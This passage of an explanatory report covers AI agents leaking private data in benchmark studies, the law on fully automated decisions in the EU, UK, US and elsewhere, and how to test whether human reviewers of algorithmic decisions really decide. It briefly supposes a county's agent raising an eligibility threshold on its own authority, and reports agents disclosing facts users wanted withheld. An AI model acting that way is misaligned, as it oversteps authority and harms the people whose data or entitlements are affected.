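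In the first test, the agents received the contents of the apps as text. Goel and Gurevych then had the two Claude models operate the apps themselves in 50 scenarios. Opus managed to produce a message or other output in 14 of them and leaked in six. In one, the user asked it to check the to-do list and send Nora "a quick message with the remaining". Opus sent her all 12 unfinished items, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. Four of the items counted as leaks under the benchmark, but the instruction was vague, and a literal-minded human assistant might have done the same.

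Three models did much better when Goel and Gurevych told them to name the recipient and the norms that apply to that person before writing anything. Among tasks that the models didn't refuse, the average leak rate fell from 52% to 16%, and the share of tasks in which they included everything needed rose from 63% to 86%. A separate filter that removed sensitive details from finished messages also cut leaks, but it couldn't identify which details the task required, so only 23% of the messages still had everything they needed.

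### Agents talking to agents

Assistants may soon deal mostly with other assistants, and a conversation gives them more chances to reveal too much. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,410 pairings in which one agent spoke for a user and another played, for example, that user's landlord or psychiatrist. The users were ten invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each. GPT-5 judged which facts suited each task, playing people with strong, moderate and little concern for privacy.

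The seven agents that represented the users ran on fairly small open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. The one that shared the most necessary facts, 46% of them, also disclosed 4.7% of the facts it should have withheld. Llama 3.1 8B shared 25% and disclosed 0.8%. These rates look much lower than Goel and Gurevych's because they count individual facts, whereas Goel and Gurevych's test counts a whole message as a leak if it contains even one forbidden fact. Agents leaked more in longer conversations, up to three times as much over six turns as over one.

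Sharma and colleagues conclude that completing tasks and leaking private facts are inherently linked in current agents. That seems too strong, because Claude Opus 4.7 completed most of Goel and Gurevych's tasks with few leaks, and a better prompt made several models more helpful while also reducing their leaks. The link may hold for smaller models, or for agents without instructions on how to choose what to share.

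Both experiments also relied on a list, made in advance, of which facts were appropriate. In the second, a language model playing three kinds of person made the list. Real users will rarely write one, so an assistant could perfectly follow its own idea of what is appropriate and still disagree with the user. The experiments also covered only facts that the agent was allowed to see, but agents can reach files without permission too.

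### Why sharing data can be worth more than selling it once

Even if everyone had an assistant without these faults that disclosed exactly what its user wanted, whether they would all be better off would depend on two unusual features of data.

Many people can use the same data at once. If the county gives Ruth ten hours of a carer's time, nobody else can have those hours, but a second research team can study her record of falls without taking anything from the first. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), call data "nonrival" for this reason and argue that society can gain a lot when many organisations use the same data. A company that owns data may refuse to share it for fear that a competitor will use it to take the company's place. In their model, consumer ownership works nearly as well as the best possible arrangement, because each person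 weighs the loss of privacy against the money from selling to every interested buyer.

Until recently, negotiating over each use of personal data seemed impractical, because nobody has time to do it 747 times a day. An AI assistant does have time, and it could sell a user's location to a traffic service, refuse it to an insurer and give the user's medical history to a university for free. But its mistakes are hard to reverse, because a buyer who receives the data can copy them indefinitely, as the losing bidders in an advertising auction can.

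### A good bargain at somebody else's expense

Data about one person often reveal facts about others. A Togolese trader who shared her mobile-money records would also have shared her customers' balances. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors show that this can make a data market do more harm than good.

In a hypothetical example, a sister and brother, Ana and Ben, may both have inherited a disease. Each would want at least £60 to reveal their genetic risk, and an insurance marketing company would pay up to £50 to know either person's risk. A sale that affected only the seller would therefore destroy value. But Ana's DNA would also give the company 80% of what it wants to know about Ben, worth £40, and selling it would do 80% as much harm to his privacy as selling his own, or £48. Her DNA is therefore worth £90 to the company. Ana's assistant bargains well and sells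 it for £65.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | £65 received − £60 of lost privacy | +£5 |
| Company | £90 of information − £65 paid | +£25 |
| Ben | £48 of lost privacy, nothing received | −£48 |
| Together | | −£18 |

Ana's assistant and the company's both did their jobs, but Ben's had no chance to object. Ben now has only £12 of privacy left to protect, so if the company approaches him, a sensible assistant would accept anything above that for data he would once have sold only for £60. Acemoglu and his co-authors show that such leaks lower the price of data and lead people to share too much. In their model, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

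A better negotiator for Ana wouldn't help Ben, because the deal leaves him out. If one assistant bargained for both of them, it would ask for at least £108, the company would refuse to pay more than £90, and there would be no sale. Acemoglu and his co-authors propose a mediator who changes the data before they reach a platform, so that they reveal less about other people. For either remedy, somebody has to work out whom the data affect, which is difficult when people are connected by a shared illness or neighbourhood rather than by family.

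Other people can also lose when an assistant is too protective. If a university wanted Ana's DNA to develop a test for the disease, Ben and thousands of strangers might benefit. An assistant that counted only her £60 would refuse unless the university paid her at least that much, even if the test were worth far more to everyone else.

The same gap exists in DUOS. A consent code records what the donor agreed to, but the donor's relatives did not consent. A data access committee can at least ask how a study would affect them.

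## Checking whether the law allows a decision with no person in it

A hospital can lawfully share Ruth Dale's record of falls with her county, and the county can still break the law if its software then sets her hours of care with nobody involved. The best-known rule on this is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Applying it means answering five questions in order:

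1. Is there a decision about a particular person?
2. Did software make it alone?
3. Does it have a legal effect on that person, or a similarly significant one?
4. If so, does an exception allow it?
5. Which safeguards does the person then get?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, Article 22 doesn't apply, although the rest of the GDPR still governs the data. If all three answers are yes and no exception applies, the decision is unlawful, even if it was accurate.

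### From a French law of 1978

France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The EU adopted the rule for public bodies and companies in a 1995 directive, which covered decisions based solely on software that evaluated things like creditworthiness or performance at work.

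The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, dropped the requirement that the software evaluate anyone. Article 22 therefore covers a fixed rule that adds up wages as well as a model that predicts behaviour. It gives people a "right not to be subject to" fully automated decisions, but the EU's Court of Justice has read this as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

### When a score counts as the decision

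The Court said so in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score. It gave her only a general outline because it regarded the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision, not SCHUFA.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, Article 22 would not have covered the agency, which knew how the score worked, and the woman would have had to rely on the bank, which had never seen the calculation and could not explain it.

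Under the ruling, the legal decision can happen at the third of the seven steps, inferring something about the person, rather than the fifth, deciding the case. If a company sold Ruth's county its 34% estimate and the county always followed such estimates, the company might legally be making the decision. But the Court didn't say how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. In the German case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. It is less clear whether the ruling applies when a lender also looks at income and refuses half the people with poor scores.

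### A person in the process, and an effect that matters

A decision can still be fully automated when an employee clicks "confirm". According to the National Law Review, a nominal review or routine approval of the system's recommendations is unlikely to count as human involvement. It advises businesses to check whether the reviewer has enough information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation. Ruth's caseworker, who has forty files to sign before lunch, probably doesn't have enough information, even if her contract gives her the authority.

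Refusing someone credit, insurance or a job, or cutting off their income, normally counts as a significant effect, but showing Ruth an advert for a stairlift normally doesn't. As a result, Article 22 applies to many allocation decisions and few use decisions. A single advertising auction can send her location to dozens of companies without affecting her enough to meet the test.

### The three exceptions

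Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Dutch law, for example, allows automated decisions that don't involve profiling when they are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

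A county can't easily use the contract exception, because Ruth applies for care under a statute. Consent is also doubtful, since someone who can't manage at home would find it hard to refuse. The remaining exception is legislation, which has to include its own safeguards.

Under the other two exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person give her side, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene. To contest the outcome, she needs to know why it went against her. The Court ruled on this in February 2025, after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

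The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, for example that she would have passed with one missed payment instead of three. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it has to show that part to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

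### The proposed change to Article 22

Lawyers disagree about when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, it isn't necessary if an employee could have made it. Hardly any automated loan decision would then count as necessary, because a person can assess almost any application given enough time.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that automation could then become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. That is a fair worry about a lender that designs its service to have no staff. But the strict reading of the current law, under which a decision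 isn't necessary if a human could make it, leaves the contract exception with almost nothing to cover, and the Commission's version would keep the right to human intervention.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has wavered on whether to change Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that seemed to have dropped the changes (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). But a recital in the Council's draft mandate of 22 June appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they can't override its articles.

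The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In Parliament, a joint draft report by two committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament as a whole had not adopted a position when The Paypers published *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* after the Council's vote. The two institutions still have to agree a final text, so the existing Article 22 remains the law.

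### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The supplier must design such a system so that people can understand its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

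These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved simplifying amendments in June, and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates their adoption to 29 June. For the uses listed above, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027.

The AI Act doesn't require a person to decide each case. A bank could have trained staff supervise its lending system and still let the system refuse applicants on its own, provided the refusals satisfied Article 22. A bank whose staff make every final decision may still be using a high-risk system and so have oversight duties under the Act, even though Article 22 doesn't apply.

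### The British rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to make most significant automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. They still need an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as a legitimate interest. As safeguards, they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

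The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". It also keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, including data about health, ethnicity and religion. Software can't make a significant decision alone with such data unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Ruth's county would gain little from the reform because its model uses hospital records.

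The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the regulator wants employers to be cautious about letting a tool make the final choice rather than just analyse candidates' data. The regulator also expects regular testing and monthly reviews for bias, and it considers a general notice or a reference to a supplier's privacy policy unlikely to be enough.

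### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of 8,000 euros or pounds. The lender's software refuses her in four seconds, without anyone looking at the application, because a credit agency gave her a score of 412 and the lender's threshold is 450.

| Question | In the EU | In the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | The refusal, and probably also the agency's score | The refusal; the SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind UK courts, so the score is less certain |
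| Did software make it alone? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the effect significant? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the lender need an exception? | Yes: contract, law or explicit consent | No, if it used no sensitive data |
| What can she ask for? | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal | Much the same |

The result differs between the EU and the UK if the lender never asked for her explicit consent, has no law authorising the decision and can't show that automation was necessary for the contract. In the EU the refusal is unlawful, even if the lender offers a prompt and careful review. The lender has to change its process and may face a fine or a compensation claim. In the UK the same refusal can be lawful as long as the safeguards work.

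The difference may be smaller than it looks for the applicant. In both places, she can ask a person to reconsider but has no right to the loan. The EU rule does more for people who never ask, because it limits which decisions a lender can automate.

The difference nearly disappears if the software also reads her bank statements and counts payments to a cancer clinic against her. That is health data, so the UK's stricter rule applies and the lender would probably need her explicit consent in both places. If the lender instead has an employee approve every refusal without reading it, both laws would probably still treat the decision as solely automated.

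A new EU consumer credit directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a separate right. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for a human explanation and review. This applies even if an employee made the final decision, so the borrower doesn't have to prove that software decided alone.

### American state rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Several states, starting with Virginia in 2023, let people opt out of profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An opt-out helps only people who know about the profiling, whereas Article 22 applies by default.

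California has more detailed rules for businesses that use software for significant decisions about matters such as housing, jobs, healthcare and lending. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must give people notice beforehand, explain on request how the system works and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules apply where software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

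The refused borrower might get little help from California's privacy law, because it exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers. She could instead rely on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s anti-discrimination law that requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a computer made the decision.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and has banned uses that discriminate. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk systems in 2024, but legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while businesses pressed for changes. Anyone relying on the Colorado law should check which version applies.

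### Canada's four levels

Under a Canadian directive for federal departments, first issued in 2019, whether a decision needs a human depends on how much harm it could do. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire about the system's effects on people's rights, health and finances, among other things. The answers produce a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision |
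|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Minor, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | 51–75% | Serious, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Above 75% | Very serious and permanent | A person |

The questionnaire also gives points for precautions, such as consulting affected groups and testing the data. Earning at least 80% of those points cuts the department's score by 15%. A system that starts at 55% then falls from level III to level II, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The precautions may well reduce errors, but they don't make a wrong decision easier to reverse.

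### Decisions that call for judgement

Since 2017, Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and an official would have had no discretion and no margin of judgement. Separate rules cover taxes and social benefits. A German tax office can automate a bill for €50,000 that follows strictly from the tax code, but an authority under the general rule can't automate a €50 grant that it may award or refuse as it sees fit. The Canadian directive might well allow the grant to be automated but not the tax bill.

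Finland passed its own rules in 2023, after its deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax authority's automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis. An authority can automate a decision if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already exercised that judgement. People have to draw up the processing rules in advance from the relevant law. This requirement appears to exclude a model that learns its own weights, like the one in Ruth's county. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision must be able to ask, free of charge, for a person to correct it.

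The Finnish approach would let Ruth's caseworker assess what help she needs and have a computer calculate the payment. That seems better suited to home care than an all-or-nothing rule, but someone still has to recognise which parts of the case need judgement.

Courts in the UK reach a similar result without a special statute. If Parliament gives an authority discretion, the authority may adopt a policy, but it must be willing to listen to someone with a good reason for an exception. Refusing to listen is called fettering discretion. The authority also can't hand its power to somebody else unless the law allows it. Doing so without that permission is unlawful delegation. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argued in 2025 that automated decisions with too little human oversight could break either rule.

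Britain's Social Security Act 1998 permits benefits decisions by computer, but Counsel notes that it presumes a human is responsible for operating the computer. A minister told Parliament in March 2025 that automated processes at the benefits department had handled 44.46 million claims. "Handled" can mean anything from sorting a form to deciding the claim, so the figure doesn't show how many decisions are open to this challenge.

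### Who made the decision

All these rules assume that there was a decision. An Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), shows why that can be in doubt. Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 a tax officer entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter offering to treat a payment of about A$839,000 as full settlement, including the interest. Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest because the officer had never decided to waive it.

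The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had not reached a conclusion about the interest, so the letter was not a decision. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that an authority should not be able to disown what looked like its decision because of what an official had or hadn't thought.

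Kerr's view seems better for the person who gets the letter, who can't know what the official was thinking. Taken literally, the majority's test would also mean that a fully automated refusal is not a decision, which could leave people with nothing to appeal under laws that let courts review "decisions". Legislatures can prevent this by treating a computer's output as the decision of a named official, as Australian social security law does. *Pintarich* is weak authority on systems that Parliament has approved in this way, because it concerned a letter that a human had helped to produce by mistake.

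In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a customer. The passenger could rely on what the chatbot told him, unlike the taxpayer, who could not rely on a letter from the tax office. The cases aren't direct opposites, since an airline answers for what it tells customers, while a tax officer can waive interest only under a statute.

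Agents make it harder to trace a decision to someone with the power to make it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it the authority to act. The paper proposes registering every agent to an identified legal person and checking its actions against legal terms as it works. Registration would help to establish whom to sue, but it would not by itself give the agent a power that its owner had no right to delegate.

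Ruth's county would face this problem if it replaced its model with an agent that raised the threshold on its own. The council had left it to managers to set the threshold, and neither the council nor the managers had authorised software to change it. Even if the county offered every applicant an explanation and a human review, a court could find the new threshold unlawful because nobody with the power to set it had done so.

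## Testing whether the person who signs makes the decision

Ruth Dale's county could avoid much of the law on automated decisions by having a caseworker review and sign every award. That works only if the review is meaningful, and a signature alone doesn't show whether it is. To find out, the county has to measure what the caseworker does with the software's output, especially when it is wrong.

### Five measures

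- The override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer overrides the software.
- Time per case shows whether she could have read the file. Forty files in a four-hour morning leave six minutes for each.
- The information on her screen limits which mistakes she can notice. If she sees only a score, she can't tell that the hospital record behind it belongs to somebody else.
- Penalties for disagreeing include anything that makes an override harder than clicking "agree", such as having to write a justification or ask a supervisor.
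- The catch rate is the share of the software's errors that reviewers correct.

Offices tend to quote the override rate because their computers already record it, but it can be very misleading. Suppose software decides 10,000 claims and gets 800 wrong. Reviewers override 100 of the decisions, correctly in 60 cases.

| | Software wrong | Software right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 60 | 40 | 100 |
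| Reviewer agrees | 740 | 9,160 | 9,900 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

When the reviewers override an output, they are right more often than not, but they catch only 60 of the 800 errors (7.5%) and turn 40 correct outputs into mistakes. If each claim can only be granted or refused, 780 wrong decisions remain, so reviewing 10,000 claims has reduced the number of wrong decisions by 20.

The same 1% override rate could come from excellent review. If the software made only 100 errors and 95 of the 100 overrides were right, reviewers would catch 95% of the errors. A higher rate isn't necessarily better. Reviewers who overrode 1,000 of the original claims at random would correct about 80 errors and create about 920, leaving twice as many wrong decisions as the software made alone.

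An office can estimate the catch rate by giving a random sample of files to second reviewers who don't see the software's output. In the example, 500 files would contain about 40 errors, of which the first reviewers would have caught about three. With three caught out of 40, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, so a small audit can show that review is failing but not exactly how badly. The method works best when there is a right answer, because two careful caseworkers might disagree about how many hours Ruth needs, and the audit would then count a difference of opinion as an error.

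### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person, and a computer turned the answers to 24 questions into a profile that determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, supposedly the furthest from finding work, could get very little. Counsellors could change the profile, but official figures showed they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that counsellors lacked time and feared their supervisors' reaction.

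Some counsellors reportedly steered the interview towards answers that would produce the profile they thought was right. The computer recorded those cases as agreement, so the override rate understated how often counsellors disagreed with the computer. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the rules on profiling belonged in a statute rather than a ministerial regulation, and the government abolished the system in 2019.

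Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software's risk level determines how much protection she gets. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that they accepted the software's level about 95% of the time. It also cited a review of 98 killings, in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

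Those deaths show how much can depend on an officer's willingness to raise a low score, but they don't show how often officers catch scores that are too low. VioGén puts most women in the lower risk levels, so many killings would fall there even if it ranked risks fairly well. In January 2025, Spain introduced a second version of VioGén that dropped the lowest level.

### Too little time and too little information

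In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. A program flagged claims where the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed the refusals in batches.

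Cigna replied that the program used simple matching rather than AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests that patients had already had. A simple rule may well be right on most such claims, but a doctor can't open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so in practice the program made the decision. Patients sued later in 2023. The Contrarian's *Pretending AI Tools Are Doctors Will Harm Millions on Medicare*, by a lawyer for the patients, reports that the courts have let the case proceed and the two sides are now exchanging evidence. Since January 2025, California has required a qualified clinician to make any refusal based on medical need.

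From 2013 the Dutch tax authority's software scored childcare benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the staff got no explanation of the score. Not having Dutch nationality was one of the factors that raised it. An official who opened a file knew that the claim had scored high, but couldn't tell whether there was a good reason for the score.

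The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families for debts they did not owe, and Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* describes the poverty and broken relationships that followed. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the privacy regulator fined the authority €2.75 million that December for its discriminatory use of nationality. Showing staff the reasons for a score would not have been enough to prevent the harm, because officials also applied a rule under which a small gap in the paperwork could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted that rule until 2019.

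### Medicare's prior-approval pilot

Medicare, the American public health insurer for people over 65 and some disabled people, is testing AI with compulsory human review. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there who want to be sure that Medicare will pay for certain services, such as steroid injections into the spine, must ask in advance. A private company in each state uses AI to help check the requests.

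Under the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a clinician must review a request and confirm that it fails Medicare's coverage criteria before a company refuses it for that reason. The patient's doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition. The company can dismiss some requests without considering whether the patient needs the treatment, for example if her Medicare number is missing.

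Early figures from Texas suggest that clinicians there are not just confirming refusals. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests were approved at first, which rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. On those figures, physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed the first stage, or 58%. That is a high rate of disagreement if the first stage was recommending refusal, but it means much less if the software was only sending doubtful cases to a doctor. The figures also don't show how many of the other 16 should have been approved.

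The companies have a financial reason to refuse requests, because Medicare pays them a share of what it saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. They lose that payment if the patient wins on appeal. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records, which show that a low quality score reduces a company's pay by only 5–10%. A company that lost 10% could make that up by refusing about 11% more requests of the same value (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, the agency can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot for poor performance, including inaccurate decisions. Those penalties are large enough to matter, but CMS can impose them for wrong refusals only if it discovers them.

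In the first three months, two of the companies together refused over 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. In March CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions", according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026). Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready.

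In April, hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to earlier levels, and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. The researchers can't yet say whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so the drop doesn't show whether the clinicians are catching wrong refusals.

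In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, and the pilot's current funding runs out on 11 December. In a June letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for approval, refusal and appeal rates in each state. Those rates would be useful, but CMS would also need to record what the software suggested before the clinician saw the request and how long the clinician spent on it.

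### When people follow the software

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a medical matching tool to help process claims for employment and support allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. The tool offers a matching profile, and then an official reviews the case and decides whether to award the benefit. According to Computer Weekly, the department warns in its risk assessment that the official's decision could become less meaningful if staff simply accept the suggestion. The warning doesn't show how often this happens.

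Automation bias is psychologists' term for this tendency to follow a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The last two figures are close to a catch rate for wrong suggestions.

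Other experiments have found less deference, or deference only in some cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three. The 904 participants in the second experiment were more likely to follow negative advice about a teacher when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

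This selective deference could be worse than following every suggestion, because reviewers would correct the software's mistakes for some groups and leave them in place for others. An overall override rate would hide the difference. But the pattern didn't appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is possible, though people may also be more careful in a survey than when they are busy at work.

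For a time, a software fault caused the Allegheny child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania to show staff wrong risk scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some scores required a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. Cigna's doctors had no time to look for such mismatches, and the Dutch officials were given no reasons they could check.

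### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human review and argued that requiring it can make things worse. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that the promise of human review makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use. If something then goes wrong, the official who signed gets the blame, although the agency chose the system and the supplier built it.

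Later evidence gives his first point some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was concentrated in tasks that required a decision. WISeR fits his second point. CMS offers clinician review as a safeguard, but critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that busy clinicians will resist the AI's suggestions.

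Defenders of human review answer that agencies can design it better. Allegheny shows that reviewers can catch errors when they have independent information. Cheng and colleagues (2022) also found that the rates at which staff there sent Black and white children's cases for investigation differed by 9 percentage points, and would have differed by 20 if staff had always followed the tool. The smaller gap shows that staff were using their own judgement, but it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

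Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. One was to have them decide before seeing it. In an online experiment where 199 people chose ingredients for meals, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. But participants liked these methods less, and a caseworker who has to use one all day might find a way around it.

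Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, list what reviewers of benefit decisions need, including time, relevant information, training and the power to overturn the result. They admit that research doesn't yet show which methods of review work best for benefits, or what the training should contain. An agency therefore has to test its own design, because there is no proven one to copy.

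One way to test whether reviewers make the decision is to slip files with known errors into their ordinary work and count how many they find. Airport security staff take a similar test when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planting errors would measure how often reviewers catch the kinds of error people think to plant, but probably not how often they would catch something like the fact about Ruth's nights, which nobody had thought to ask about.

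Good review also takes up time that the software was supposed to save. Reading 10,000 files for 20 minutes each takes about 3,300 hours, roughly a year's work for two full-time employees. If the county can't afford that, it could properly review fewer cases, such as refusals and applications with unusual facts, and admit that software decides the others.

Green's proposal is fairly close to this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of human review works, and open the plan to public scrutiny before they start. This seems right for a new system, because the agency can still decide not to use it. For a system already in use, an audit of the catch rate would show whether the review has been worth doing.

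### What outsiders can find out

Someone outside the agency usually can't see how often reviewers catch errors, and may not be able to find out that software was involved. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions. Nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten didn't mention them. None of the 23 had published a policy on using them.

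The other 19 agencies may not have been hiding anything, because an agency can have the authority to automate a decision without using it. The commissioner did not ask them whether they used it, but found evidence from other sources that two of them had automated decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a regulator that said in a published statement that it used no AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been accurate, because a fee formula isn't necessarily AI, but a reader could easily conclude that a person checked the fee.

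From 10 December 2026, Australia's privacy law requires the organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies whether software makes or heavily influences decisions with serious consequences for people. According to Mondaq, the policies must describe the kinds of decision and personal information involved. Under such a rule, Ruth could learn that software had helped to set her hours even if a caseworker signed the award, but she wouldn't learn how long the caseworker had spent on her file.

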